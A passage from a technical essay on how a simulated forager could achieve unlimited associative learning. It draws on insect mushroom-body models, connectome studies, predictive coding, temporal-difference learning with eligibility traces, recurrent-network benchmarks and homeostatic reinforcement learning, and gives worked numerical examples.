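Both programs take their list of compounds from the experimental design, so the experimenter has in effect told the learner which combinations might matter. A forager in an open arena has no such list. If it can detect 20 features, each present or absent, it would need a unit for each of 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations, and ten more features would bring the number above a billion. Limiting the units to pairs would reduce the number for 20 features to 190, but the forager could then fail when the right choice depends on three features at once. A forager that learned only through units for exact combinations would also generalise badly, because it would treat a cylinder with one faded feature as an entirely new object.

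### Random expansion in the insect brain

Insects seem to avoid the problem by using many cells that respond to random mixtures of features. In the mushroom bodies, projection neurons carrying information about smells connect to a much larger population called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell receives input from only a few projection neurons, and inhibition silences all but the most strongly driven cells. A given smell therefore activates a small, fairly distinctive set of Kenyon cells. A few output neurons receive input from the whole population, and learning changes the strength of those connections.

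Peng and Chittka (2017), in *A Simple Computational Model of the Bee Mushroom Body*, simulated this circuit with 100 projection neurons, 4,000 Kenyon cells and two output neurons, one for reward and one for punishment. A honeybee has 800 to 900 projection neurons, about 170,000 Kenyon cells and some 400 output neurons. In the model each Kenyon cell receives input from 5 to 15 randomly chosen projection neurons. For each smell the program computes

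K = h(WP),

where P is the activity of the projection neurons, W holds the connection strengths, and h sets the 5% of Kenyon cells with the largest input to 1 and the rest to 0. The function h does the essential work. Without it, K would be a set of weighted sums, and the output neurons could do no more with it than with the original features.

The circuit can separate a mixture from its parts. Suppose two smells, A and B, activate different halves of the projection neurons. Smell A activates the Kenyon cells with many connections to the first half, and B activates those with many connections to the second. The mixture activates every projection neuron, so before learning, the Kenyon cells that respond to it are those with the full 15 connections, from either half or both. Many of these cells did not respond to either smell alone, so they can act as configural cues without having been assigned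 to the mixture in advance. Many of the cells that responded to A do not respond to the mixture.

Peng and Chittka trained 100 simulated bees, each with its own random wiring, for five blocks of four trials. The simulated bees learned both positive and negative patterning, whether the two smells shared 40% of their active projection neurons or none. They also learned both tasks with more realistic activity patterns derived from fruit fly recordings. Peng and Chittka had not tuned the model for these tasks. As they raised the share of active Kenyon cells from 0.5% to 50%, the codes for the mixture and its parts became more alike, and the simulated bees' responses to them differed less. This fits experiments showing that real bees need inhibitory feedback in the mushroom bodies to solve such problems. But real bees can still learn that a single smell brings a reward when their mushroom bodies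 are blocked, so *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* (MaBouDi, Shimazaki and colleagues, 2017) models a pathway that bypasses them.

Better discrimination comes with poorer generalisation. When each Kenyon cell received input from about half the projection neurons, the simulated bees became better at generalising to similar smells and worse at patterning. Allowing the connections into the Kenyon cells to change with learning had a similar effect. A programmer building the forager would face the same trade-off, since the forager should recognise a blue striped cylinder when it is dusty but not mistake a spotted one for it.

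The model also lacks prediction error, which UAL requires. Its connections change by a fixed amount after each reward or punishment, up to a limit, regardless of the reward the bee already expected. It can therefore learn compounds but has no mechanism for blocking. Replacing the fixed amount with the Rescorla-Wagner error would be easy, but would require running the tests again.

There are more than 10^340 ways to choose the circuit's 200 active cells from 4,000, though many of these sets overlap too much to be useful and the wiring could never produce most of them. Each output neuron has only 4,000 adjustable connections, so it cannot hold exact, independently chosen values for more than 4,000 patterns. The forager could therefore learn about almost any combination it met, but not about all of them together, which is roughly what "unlimited" means in the theory.

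### Does the exact wiring matter?

Electron microscopy has produced connectomes, maps of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them, so researchers can now use measured wiring instead of random connections. *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (2026) reports between 1,761 and 2,406 Kenyon cells across several fruit fly connectomes, averaging five or six olfactory inputs each. It also cites theoretical work that finds a small number of inputs per cell to be optimal.

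The most useful result for someone building a model comes from the fly larva. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) describes a simulation in which the average correlation between the codes for different smells fell from 0.831 in the projection neurons to 0.675 in the Kenyon cells. The number of independent dimensions in the code grew by a factor of 1.42 with the real wiring, and by 1.37 on average with the connections shuffled but the number per cell unchanged. The ranges overlapped almost completely, so the benefit came from sparse expansion in general rather than the larva's specific wiring.

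Results for learning are less settled. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) used an adult fly model with 685 projection neurons and 5,177 Kenyon cells, which learned 60 smells in sequence. The measured wiring beat the control wiring in 51% of all parameter settings tried and in 88% of those where the model learned well. However, brain imaging places real flies in a range where the model with the measured wiring fails. Choosing settings because they make a model work can therefore make the measured wiring seem better than it is. A modeller who tuned a forager until it passed its tests would run a similar risk.

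*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) added learning to a simulation of an entire fly brain. After 30 pairings of one smell with punishment, the simulated fly's avoidance signal for that smell had risen by about 11 Hz, compared with 1.4 Hz for a smell presented without punishment. The effect almost disappeared when the learning rule acted on randomly reassigned Kenyon cells. This suggests that the wiring into the Kenyon cells may be random, but learning has to change the connections of the cells that fired. The learned response to a second smell later reached 85.5% of the strength it would have had in an untrained brain. These tests used one smell at a time, so they show that the model can learn about a specific smell, but not that it can learn a compound.

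Most of this work concerns smell, whereas the forager needs vision and ideally a combination of senses. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* uses Kenyon cells to learn visual patterns, and its simulated bee learned to choose the rewarded patterns and reject the punished ones. Okray, Jacob and colleagues (2023) found in *Multisensory learning binds neurons into a cross-modal memory engram* that training real flies with a colour and a smell together improved memory even when each was later tested alone. Training had linked two groups of Kenyon cells, so that either stimulus activated both. This binding across the senses differs from the kind in Bronfman and colleagues' 2016 definition, which requires that the animal not respond to the separate features, because these flies responded to them more strongly. Their memory resembles completing a partial pattern, which UAL also needs but which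 a test for configural learning would count as a failure.

### Predictive coding step by step

A simple version of the predictive coding that Bronfman and colleagues propose for the sensory integrating unit needs four quantities. Let s be the signals from the primary sensory units, x the integrating unit's current estimate of what is present, m the estimate that memory suggests, and W the weights that translate an estimate into expected signals. The program then repeats these steps:

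1. Predict the signals from the current estimate: Wx.
2. Compute the error in the signals, e₁ = s − Wx, and the disagreement with memory, e₂ = x − m.
3. Adjust the estimate: Δx = η(p₁Wᵀe₁ − p₂e₂).
4. Once the estimate has settled, adjust the weights slightly: ΔW = κp₁e₁xᵀ.

The numbers η and κ set the speeds of perception and learning. Wᵀ applies the same weights in the opposite direction to send errors upwards. The precisions p₁ and p₂ set how much the system relies on its senses and its memory. Steps 3 and 4 both reduce F = ½(p₁|e₁|² + p₂|e₂|²), the total squared error weighted by precision. In a deeper hierarchy, m is the prediction from the level above, and every level repeats the same steps.

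Suppose the forager returns to its blue striped cylinder and finds mud over half the stripes. The blue signal is 1 and the stripe signal is 0.5. Let the estimate x be a single number for how strongly the familiar cylinder is present, with both weights and both precisions equal to 1. The forager starts from its memory estimate, x = 1. The blue prediction matches its signal and the stripe prediction is 0.5 too high, so with η = 0.2 the estimate falls to 0.9. The next step takes it to 0.86, and it settles at about 0.83. The forager now represents the stripes at 0.83 although its sensors measure 0.5, so memory has partly filled in the missing stripes. If the mud stays, step 4 gradually lowers the weight for stripes, and the forager comes to expect a dirty cylinder.

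Like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, step 4 multiplies an error by the activity of whatever made the prediction. But the system learns to predict sensory signals as well as rewards, so it can learn what cylinders look like before it finds food in one.

This version, however, cannot solve negative patterning. For a fixed memory estimate, x settles to a weighted sum of the sensory signals plus a constant, so the proof above applies to any output computed from x with further weights and a threshold. Adding levels does not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The arrows up and down in the 2016 diagram are therefore not enough to produce compounds. The units also need some nonlinearity, such as a threshold below which they give no output, or competition like that among Kenyon cells.

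Unlike random expansion, predictive coding can reconstruct hidden parts, use context and tune its units to combinations that actually occur. It can also detect that something is new, since an unfamiliar object leaves a large error that no available estimate can remove. But it needs experience to tune its units and time to settle on an estimate, whereas the mushroom-body model gives a new mixture a usable code in one pass, with no predictions from above. This counts against the 2016 paper's claim that UAL requires predictive coding, at least for compound stimuli. A later section discusses what such small circuits imply for the link between learning and consciousness.

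### Creating a new unit when predictions fail

Ordinary predictive coding adjusts the weights of existing units. Aksyuk (2023), in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, proposes that the brain also adds units, through "learning by binding". When several large prediction errors occur together and last longer than a set interval, the system recruits a spare unit and gives it exactly the weights needed to cancel them. Aksyuk's example is a loud red car on the left. The perceptions of "loud", "red", "car" and "left" are all unexpected and persist together, so the system binds them into a new object, which can then become part of a larger scene. The new weights fade to zero within the span of short-term memory unless the object reappears, in which case they become more stable and eventually permanent.

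This would let the forager learn the look of the blue striped cylinder from a single encounter. It would also avoid the million prepared units, because the forager would create a unit only for a combination that had surprised it. The threshold and the interval would need careful setting, because if they were too low, the forager would bind passing shadows to nearby objects.

Aksyuk argues that these newly bound structures are the contents of consciousness, in the sense of information available for reasoning, memory and action. The argument rests on their resemblance to conscious experience. They are unified but have distinct parts, the system can hold them in working memory and recall them from a fragment, and only a few form at a time, much as conscious experience is limited to a small part of what the brain processes. Someone who thinks that experience requires more will not find the resemblance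 decisive. The proposal is also conceptual. Aksyuk cites a related simulation in which a system acquired new concepts by recruiting spare units, but it did not include the timing of errors or the fading of unused units, both central to learning by binding.

In *The mesoanatomy of the cortex, minimization of free energy, and generative cognition*, Wright and Bourke (2023) argue that unlimited associative learning follows naturally from the way connections in the cortex organise themselves to reduce prediction error. They draw on earlier simulations of how the cortex grows, but call their use of the error-minimising principle "more qualitative than quantitative". Their account offers a possible reason why a cortex would develop suitable units, whereas Peng and Chittka's simulated bees actually learned to tell a mixture from its parts.

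## Learning across time gaps and in chains

The units described so far let the forager recognise a blue striped cylinder and give it a value if food follows at once. For trace conditioning, the memory unit must also retain some information about the cylinder during the interval before the food. For second-order conditioning, the cylinder's learned value must act as the reward when the forager learns about the red lamp. The reward error in the 2016 diagram does not allow this.

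### A prediction that serves as a reward

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, solves the second problem by counting a change in expectations as part of what the forager receives. At every time step the program computes

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), and then ΔV(now) = αδ.

Here r is the food received on that step, V(now) and V(next) are the values of what the forager perceives before and after the step, and α is the learning rate. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later food worth less than immediate food. If nothing of value comes next, the rule reduces to the simple one from the first section.

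Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, the cylinder is already worth 0.9 and the lamp is worth 0. When the lamp lights up and the cylinder appears, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, so the lamp gains 0.081 without any food. If no food follows the cylinder either, the next error is 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the cylinder's value falls to 0.81. Each time the forager learns about the lamp without food, the cylinder therefore loses some of the value that this learning depends on.

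| Pairings without food | Value of the lamp | Value of the cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The lamp's value peaks at 0.31, about a third of the cylinder's starting value. If the experimenter stops there and pairs a whistle with the lamp, again without food, the whistle's value peaks at 0.11, and a further stimulus before the whistle would peak at 0.04. The rule sets no limit on the number of links, but after three or four there is hardly any value left to pass on.

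Long chains last only if food keeps arriving at the end. With food worth 1 after every run, the cylinder's value settles at 1, the lamp's at 0.9, the whistle's at 0.81, and that of a stimulus ten links before the cylinder at 0.35. Learning these values is slow because value moves back one link per run. The fifth stimulus back from the food gains nothing until the fifth run, when it gains less than 0.00001.

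### What chains alone can achieve

A-learning is a reinforcement-learning model built on principles from research on animal learning. *Discerning Quantity*, a comparison of two learning agents, gives its rule for a stimulus s that another stimulus s′ follows:

Δw(s) = α[u(s′) + w(s′) − w(s)].

The term u is a primary value, such as that of food, and w is a learned one. This is the temporal-difference rule with a discount factor of 1. The lamp would gain 0.09 from its first pairing. If every run ended with food, each stimulus in a chain would eventually reach full value, however long the chain. Length would matter only if the steps had negative primary value. If each step had a value of −0.02, a stimulus ten links further back would be worth 0.2 less.

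The approach goes back to Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda's *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016). Their model learns sequences of behaviour by chaining. The last action before food gains value first, then the situation that makes this action possible becomes rewarding, and so on back through the sequence. Enquist and colleagues propose that such a learner can arrive at optimal behaviour in a wide range of natural circumstances.

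*What can associative learning do for planning?* uses the model to simulate two planning studies, one with orangutans and bonobos and the other with ravens. The simulations reproduced the key patterns within each study and the differences between them. The paper explains the behavior by second-order value. Once a stick has helped an ape reach food, the stick itself becomes valuable to the ape, so picking it up is immediately rewarding and the ape need not picture a future meal. *Social learning through associative processes* extends the model to a variety of social-learning phenomena that researchers often treat as separate, adding only inborn predispositions, such as finding companions more noticeable or more rewarding.

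In these cases the modellers already knew the animals' results, so the simulations show that associative learning could be enough, not that apes and ravens rely on it. The planning paper concludes only that nobody can rule out the associative explanation. *Discerning Quantity* places an A-learning agent in a harder setting, Animal-AI, a virtual arena of 40 by 40 units for tests drawn from comparative psychology. The agent has to move around the arena, and its behaviour determines which stimuli it meets.

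A chain of this kind requires little memory. *Sequences and animal intelligence* mentions gulls that take bags of crisps and tear them open, and fish that learned to drive a vehicle towards a pink target. Each action leads to a new state that the animal can identify, and that state prompts the next action, so the animal need not remember the earlier ones. A time gap breaks the chain. After the cylinder vanishes, the forager sees only bare floor, so the bare floor gets the credit when food arrives. The forager sees bare floor all day, mostly without food, so that credit soon disappears and almost none of it reaches the cylinder.

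### Three ways to bridge a gap

The cheapest solution is an eligibility trace, a fading mark on each connection that records how recently it was in use. If x is 1 while a stimulus is present and 0 otherwise, its trace e changes at every step by

e ← γλe + x,

and the program multiplies each error by e before changing the stimulus's value. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the mark fades. Traces also speed up chains. With λ = 0.9, the fifth stimulus back from the food gains 0.043 on the very first run.

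If the cylinder appears for one step and food arrives after ten steps of bare floor, the cylinder's trace has by then shrunk to 0.81¹⁰, or 0.12, so the cylinder gets only 12% of the credit that immediate food would have given it. If the floor's value stays at zero, the cylinder's value levels off at 0.12, though the correct value for food at that distance is 0.35. With thirty steps of bare floor, it levels off at 0.002 instead of 0.04. Setting λ to 1 removes the shortfall but also gives more credit to everything else the forager passed in the meantime.

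An eligibility trace affects only learning and leaves the forager with no expectation during the gap. Its prediction of food jumps when the cylinder appears and drops to zero when the cylinder vanishes, so the food is completely unexpected every time. An experimenter who measured only the approach to the cylinder would still record successful trace conditioning. Birch and colleagues connect trace conditioning with working memory, but a learner with eligibility traces can pass this test without keeping any representation of the cylinder in mind. A stricter test would check whether the forager prepares for food at the right moment during the gap.

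To do that, the forager needs some internal activity that lasts and changes after the cylinder has gone. A programmer can supply a fading copy of each stimulus as an extra input. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, analysed the version in which the copy z is a running average of the observations y:

z ← λz + (1 − λ)y.

They proved that, under mild conditions, two different finite histories never produce the same z, so the average preserves everything the agent has seen. But old differences become tiny, because two histories that agree over the last m steps give averages at most √2·λᵐ apart. With λ = 0.9, this bound is 0.49 after ten steps and 0.007 after fifty, so a learner that has to treat the two histories differently must respond very sharply to a very small difference in z.

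The activity can also come from a recurrent network, in which units feed their output back to one another. Such a network can learn what to keep and for how long, whereas a fading copy treats every stimulus alike, but it is hard to train. The usual method, truncated backpropagation through time, stores the network's activity over the last T steps and traces each error back through them. It generally can't learn to link events more than T steps apart, so the memory and computation it needs grow in proportion to the gap. Real-time recurrent learning instead carries forward a record of how each connection has affected the current activity. The memory and computation it needs at each step don't depend on the gap, but in a fully connected network the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the number of units multiplies it by sixteen.

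The remaining option is for the forager to record what it sees at each step and search the record when food arrives. An octopus-inspired agent in a later section has an episodic memory. An exact record doesn't fade, but it grows with every step, and the forager still has to find the relevant entry. Standard attention, the mechanism in transformer networks, compares every pair of entries, so a record four times as long takes sixteen times as much computation. Learning a separate value for each possible sequence of observations scales even worse. With three possible observations per step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps and about 200 trillion of thirty.

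| Method | What the forager keeps | What happens as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility trace | One fading number per connection | Cost stays the same, but credit shrinks exponentially |
| Fading copy of the stimulus | One or a few numbers per stimulus | Cost stays the same, but old events become hard to tell apart |
| Recurrent network, truncated training | Current activity and the last T steps | Memory and computation grow in proportion |
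| Recurrent network, real-time training | Current activity and a record of each connection's influence | Cost stays the same, but it is very high for large networks |
| Stored episodes | A record of past steps | Storage grows in proportion, and pairwise comparison with the square |

Eberhard and colleagues tested agents in a T-maze, where a signal at the entrance indicates which way to turn at the end of a corridor. An agent with running averages handled considerably longer corridors than one with a stored window of recent observations. Programmers can also combine methods. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) trains a recurrent driving controller on expert demonstrations, then continues training it as it drives, using temporal-difference errors, eligibility traces and a form of real-time recurrent learning.

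### A benchmark from the eyeblink laboratory

A rabbit that hears a tone before a puff of air to the eye learns to close its inner eyelid in advance, even if the tone has stopped before the puff comes. Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues (2020), in *From eye-blinks to state construction*, turned this experiment into a test for learning programs. A signal lasts four steps, and a later signal, representing the puff, lasts two. The delay between their starts varies randomly across trials, from 7 to 13 steps in the short version, 14 to 26 in the medium and 20 to 40 in the long. Ten distractors, which carry no information about the puff, switch on and off throughout. The most frequent appears every 10 steps on average and the least frequent every 100.

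At each step the program predicts the discounted sum of future puffs. Its score is the squared difference between this prediction and the true sum, averaged over two million steps (15,000 to 18,000 trials), so both slow learning and poor final accuracy worsen the score.

Rafiee and colleagues used temporal-difference learning throughout and varied only the memory. A program with no memory, which registered only current signals, predicted almost nothing during the gap. Two hand-designed sets of fading traces did well at every delay. In one, each signal sets off a series of overlapping pulses that become lower and broader with time, so the program can learn a separate weight for each stage of the wait. A network with fixed random recurrent connections managed the short delay but did barely better than the memoryless program at the long one.

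With truncated training, the LSTM and the GRU, two recurrent networks with gates that protect their memory, handled the medium delay, which averaged 20 steps, only when training reached back at least 20 steps. At the long delay, no network with truncated training did well, even when training reached back 40 steps. An LSTM with real-time recurrent learning was accurate at all three delays, but Rafiee and colleagues consider that this method requires too much computation to use in practice. Feeding the fading traces into the recurrent networks as extra inputs helped a good deal. Networks with truncated training then did about equally well however far back training reached.

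A harder task in the same benchmark, trace patterning, combines the time gap with compound stimuli. Eight signals are presented together, each either on or off, and eight particular patterns predict the later event. The task again includes 10 distractors, and the outcome is wrong on 10% of trials. The hand-designed traces failed at every delay because they represent each signal separately. Real-time recurrent learning predicted accurately at an average delay of 10 steps, but no method was accurate at 20 or 30 steps, even after five million steps of training. Trace patterning is the benchmark's closest task to unlimited associative learning, but it covers only compounds and time gaps. It has no second-order problem, and because the program only predicts, its behaviour never affects what happens next.

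Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed for training. *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks* (2023) uses a version of trace patterning with delays of 24 to 36 steps and patterns in which three of six features are on. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, White and colleagues, 2024) returns to the simpler trace-conditioning task with a network whose units do not feed into one another. Each unit holds two numbers that behave like the tip of a clock hand, turning by a fixed angle and shrinking by a fixed fraction at every step. The position of the hand therefore indicates how long ago a signal came, and the network learns the angle and the rate of shrinking. Because the units are separate, the computation needed for real-time recurrent learning grows only in proportion to the number of connections.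 With a limit of 15,000 arithmetic operations per step, these networks predicted better than GRUs with truncated training, whatever the truncation length. They also predicted better than GRUs that had the same number of connections and were allowed more computation.

Rafiee and colleagues note that animals learn eyeblink conditioning in a few hundred trials, while their programs needed thousands. Trial counts may be a misleading comparison, though. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals' learning rate rises in proportion to the time between rewards, so an animal needs about a tenth as many rewards if they come ten times further apart. A temporal-difference rule with a fixed learning rate α doesn't include this effect, so a modeller who wanted the forager to learn at an animal's pace would have to make α depend on how often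 food arrives.

### A recurrent network modelled on the cortex

*Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2025) gives a more biological account of what learning across a gap might involve. The network learns to respond to the cylinder exactly as it already responds to food, so the cylinder triggers whatever food normally triggers. Each stimulus is a pattern of 20 ones and zeros, and the same 64 neurons respond to all of them in different mixtures. The network therefore has to reproduce the right level of activity in every neuron rather than just switch on a "food" cell.

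Each neuron has two compartments, like the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. Food drives the cell body directly. The remembered cylinder, together with signals from the other neurons, arrives at the distant dendrites. A connection onto the dendrites changes by

ΔW = η(S) × (actual firing − firing predicted by the dendrites) × input.

The dendrites learn to predict how the cell body will respond to food, and both quantities are available locally in every neuron. The learning rate η(S) depends on surprise, S. When food arrives, S is 1 minus the network's expectation of food. If no food arrives, S is the negative of that expectation, which makes the learning rate negative, and the network unlearns. A separate recurrent circuit of 64 neurons holds the cylinder's pattern during the gap.

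When stimulus and food overlapped in time, the network learned 16 pairs in 500 trials, or about 31 per pair. With two pairs, it needed about five trials per pair. The number of trials grew as the number of pairs to the power 1.70, so twice as many pairs took about 3.2 times as many trials, probably because learning one pair partly undid others. When there was a gap between stimulus and food, the network, like animals, learned well at short delays and worse at long ones. It did so because its memory circuit leaks. The model also reproduced blocking and faster relearning after extinction, and it learned to ignore misleading cues. Suppose food always comes, the cylinder precedes it on 80% of trials, and a beep sounds only on some of the trials with a cylinder. Both cues gain value at first, but the beep eventually loses all of its value because it never predicts food on its own.

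Vafidis and Rangel used the same settings for nearly all these experiments, which makes it less likely that they tuned the model to each result. But the comparison with animals' speed of learning is a little generous to the model, because they trained its memory circuit by backpropagation on ten million practice trials before any conditioning began. They say they needed a working short-term memory and were not modelling how a brain acquires one. The model therefore shows how a cortex could use such a memory, while the benchmark deals with the harder problem of learning what to remember.

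The network erases an association during extinction, so it cannot explain why extinguished responses often return by themselves. When two stimuli appear together, Vafidis and Rangel give each stimulus its own network and add the two expectations. This method would fail on negative patterning for the reason given in the previous section.

They did not test second-order conditioning, and their equations suggest that the model would fail. The model learns only when food arrives or fails to arrive, and only food drives the cell bodies independently of the dendrites. If the lamp came on before a familiar cylinder and no food followed, the surprise would be negative, so the cylinder would lose value and the lamp would gain none. Adding a temporal-difference error, so that the cylinder's appearance itself produced a positive surprise, might fix this. But the cell bodies would also need a signal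 to copy, because the neurons learn a pattern of activity, not just a value.

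## Values that change with the body's needs

In the learning rules so far, food has had a fixed value, usually 1. The reinforcing integrating unit has to produce that value, which can't be constant for a forager that must maintain its body. Bronfman and colleagues reason that because evolution can't have fixed the value of a new compound stimulus such as blue stripes, the unit's output must depend on the state of the whole body.

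That conclusion needs a further premise, because blue stripes could acquire a fixed value from the food that follows them. The practical case is stronger, because a robot with fixed values would keep charging a full battery while its motors overheated. Bronfman and colleagues add that the unit must provide a "common currency" for rewards and punishments. For example, a forager that can reach water only by crossing a hot floor has to weigh thirst against heat. They define value as whatever in the nervous system changes behaviour according to a cue's importance, which doesn't presuppose any feeling. The definition comes from Krichmar and Edelman, who built value systems into their Darwin robots.

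### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by its effect on the body. Each bodily variable, such as water or temperature, has a set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

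r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose the set point for water is 10 and the drive is the squared distance from it. A forager at 4 that drinks two units moves to 6, so the drink is worth (10 − 4)² − (10 − 6)² = 36 − 16 = 20. For a forager at 9, the same drink overshoots to 11 and is worth 1 − 1 = 0. At 10 it is worth −4, which makes it a punishment. Bigger drinks are better only up to a point. For the forager at 4, six units are worth 36, but twelve are worth 0 because they leave it at 16, as far from the set point as it started.

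This also removes the circularity in the 2016 account, where the reinforcing unit and the association unit each depended on the other's result. The program measures the body's state before and after the outcome, takes the difference as the reward, and uses that reward to calculate the prediction error.

With several needs, Keramati and Gutkin use

D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point. They choose n > m > 1 to match animal behaviour. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need still gives the squared distance, but needs now affect one another. If the forager at 4 is also six units short of sugar, the drink is worth 11.5 instead of 20. Animals show similar effects: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

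The formula also provides the common currency for comparing heat and thirst. If crossing the hot floor leaves the forager three units too warm, the crossing and the drink together are worth 17.6 at a water level of 4 and −8.1 at 9, so the forager should cross at 4 but not at 9. The formula also makes the forager cautious. At a water level of 4, two guaranteed units of water are worth 20, but an even chance of four units or none is worth only 16.

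An agent rewarded for reducing thirst might be expected to make itself thirsty on purpose. Discounting prevents this. With a discount γ of 0.9, letting the water level fall from 10 to 8 costs 4, and drinking it back one step later earns only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. For any path that ends at the set point,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

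The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing the later deviations in the second bracket. The policy that collects the most discounted reward therefore also keeps the body closest to balance. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bracket drops out, and a path through a dangerous state earns as much as a direct one.

An animal cannot learn that an extreme state is fatal by entering it. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never moved more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Whether such deviations are safe depends on where the fatal limit lies. The simulation also made recovery easy, because an agent could reverse every step.

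The theory also covers behaviour that looks harmful at first. In one experiment, rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A system that only corrects existing deficits would not do this. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to warm up at the cue because this reduced their total deviation from normal later.

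Digestion is too slow to provide a teaching signal, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste and smell and compute the reward from that estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Satiety, however, depended only on the total amount of water the animals received by either route. The model reproduces both results because the estimate drives learning, while the water itself changes the body's internal state.

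The estimate can also be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no calories. If a taste adds a bonus T to a portion of size K, the squared-distance agent behaves as though its set point were higher by T/(2K). A bonus of 4 on a two-unit portion would make the forager aim for 11 instead of 10.

### Stored values and computed values

In an outcome devaluation test, an experimenter trains an animal to work for a food, then lowers the food's value outside the task, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. The experimenter then checks whether the animal still works for the food, usually without delivering any, so that the animal can't learn from receiving the devalued food during the test.

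Suppose an experimenter keeps the forager at a water level of 4 and gives it two units of water each time it pushes the blue striped cylinder. The forager then drinks from a bowl until its level reaches 9, and the experimenter shuts off the cylinder's supply. Two versions of the forager both push anything worth more than 1. The first stores the value of each action and has a learning rate of 0.5. The second stores what each action leads to and works out the value when it has to choose.

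| Stage | Stored values | Computed values |
|---|---|---|
| After training at 4 | "Push" has a value of 20 | "Push" leads to two units of water |
| After drinking from the bowl | The entry is still 20 | The entry is still two units |
| On seeing the cylinder at 9 | Looks up 20 | Computes (10 − 9)² − (10 − 11)² = 0 |
| First choice | Pushes | Drives on |
| Later trials | Halves the value after each failure and pushes four more times | Does not push |

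With a learning rate of 0.1, the first forager would push 29 times before giving up. A higher learning rate shortens the delay but can't prevent the first push, because nothing has happened at the cylinder yet to change the entry. The second forager also adapts when it gets thirstier. If its water level falls to 2, it immediately values the push at 64 − 36 = 28, more than any reward it received in training.

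Both foragers use the homeostatic definition of reward, so making reward depend on the body is not enough to produce quick revaluation. Keramati and Gutkin describe both designs. In one, the agent computes the reward when the outcome arrives and stores it as the action's value. In the other, the agent learns to predict the outcome's sensory properties and values the predicted outcome according to its body's current state.

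In one intermediate design, the forager stores a separate value for each bodily state. If it has pushed the cylinder at level 9 before, it has an entry of 0 for that state and stops at once, without predicting anything. An experimenter who devalues a reward by feeding the animal should therefore make sure it has never worked for that reward when full. Storage also becomes a problem, because with eleven levels for each of three needs, every object would need 1,331 entries. The forager would have to learn them separately or generalise between them.

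Keeping one stored value and scaling it by the current need takes fewer resources. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory this way by modeling how the basal ganglia might adjust learned values to the body's state. The simplest scaling multiplies the size of the drink by the steepness of the drive, which gives 24 at a water level of 4 and 4 at a level of 9. The correct values are 20 and 0. With scaling, the forager is much less motivated at 9, but it still pushes because the multiplication ignores the overshoot.

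The temporal-difference rule from the previous section has trouble with quick revaluation. It passes a stored value back from the cylinder to the red lamp, so the lamp keeps its old value even after the forager has drunk its fill. A programmer can fix this by having the same rule pass back predictions of water instead. The cylinder then predicts two units and the lamp, with a discount of 0.9, predicts 1.8. When the forager calculates the lamp's value at the moment of choice, it gets 18.4 if it is at 4 and 0.4 if it is at 9. The discount makes these figures approximate, but the forager can revalue the whole chain at once without searching through possible futures.

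To respond to spoiled food or water, the forager must also store what an action yields separately from what that yield does to the body. Suppose the cylinder's water comes from a particular spring, and the forager falls ill after drinking the same water from a bowl. If it has stored "pushing adds two units of water to my body", the illness leaves that entry unchanged. If it has one entry for "pushing leads to spring water" and another for what spring water does to the body, a single bad drink can change the second entry, and with it the value of pushing. Illness is therefore a stricter test than a full stomach, because the forager can't pass it just by reading its body's current state.

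The fifth feature of UAL therefore requires a prediction of which outcome will follow, stored separately from that outcome's effect on the body, and a reinforcing unit that can evaluate outcomes before they happen. In the 2016 diagram, the reinforcing unit responds to food that is present. The two-way link in the minimal architecture would let the association unit send the reinforcing unit predicted outcomes as well. Instead of just two output neurons for reward and punishment, the small circuit that Peng and Chittka modelled would need an output for each kind of outcome and a way to weigh those outputs against the body's needs.

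The forager doesn't have to learn all of this from scratch. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a "partially model-based" agent that has a model of how its own body changes and which state it prefers, but has no information about where resources are. A robot's designer could easily supply the model of the body, having chosen the battery and knowing how it drains.

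### Drives that compete

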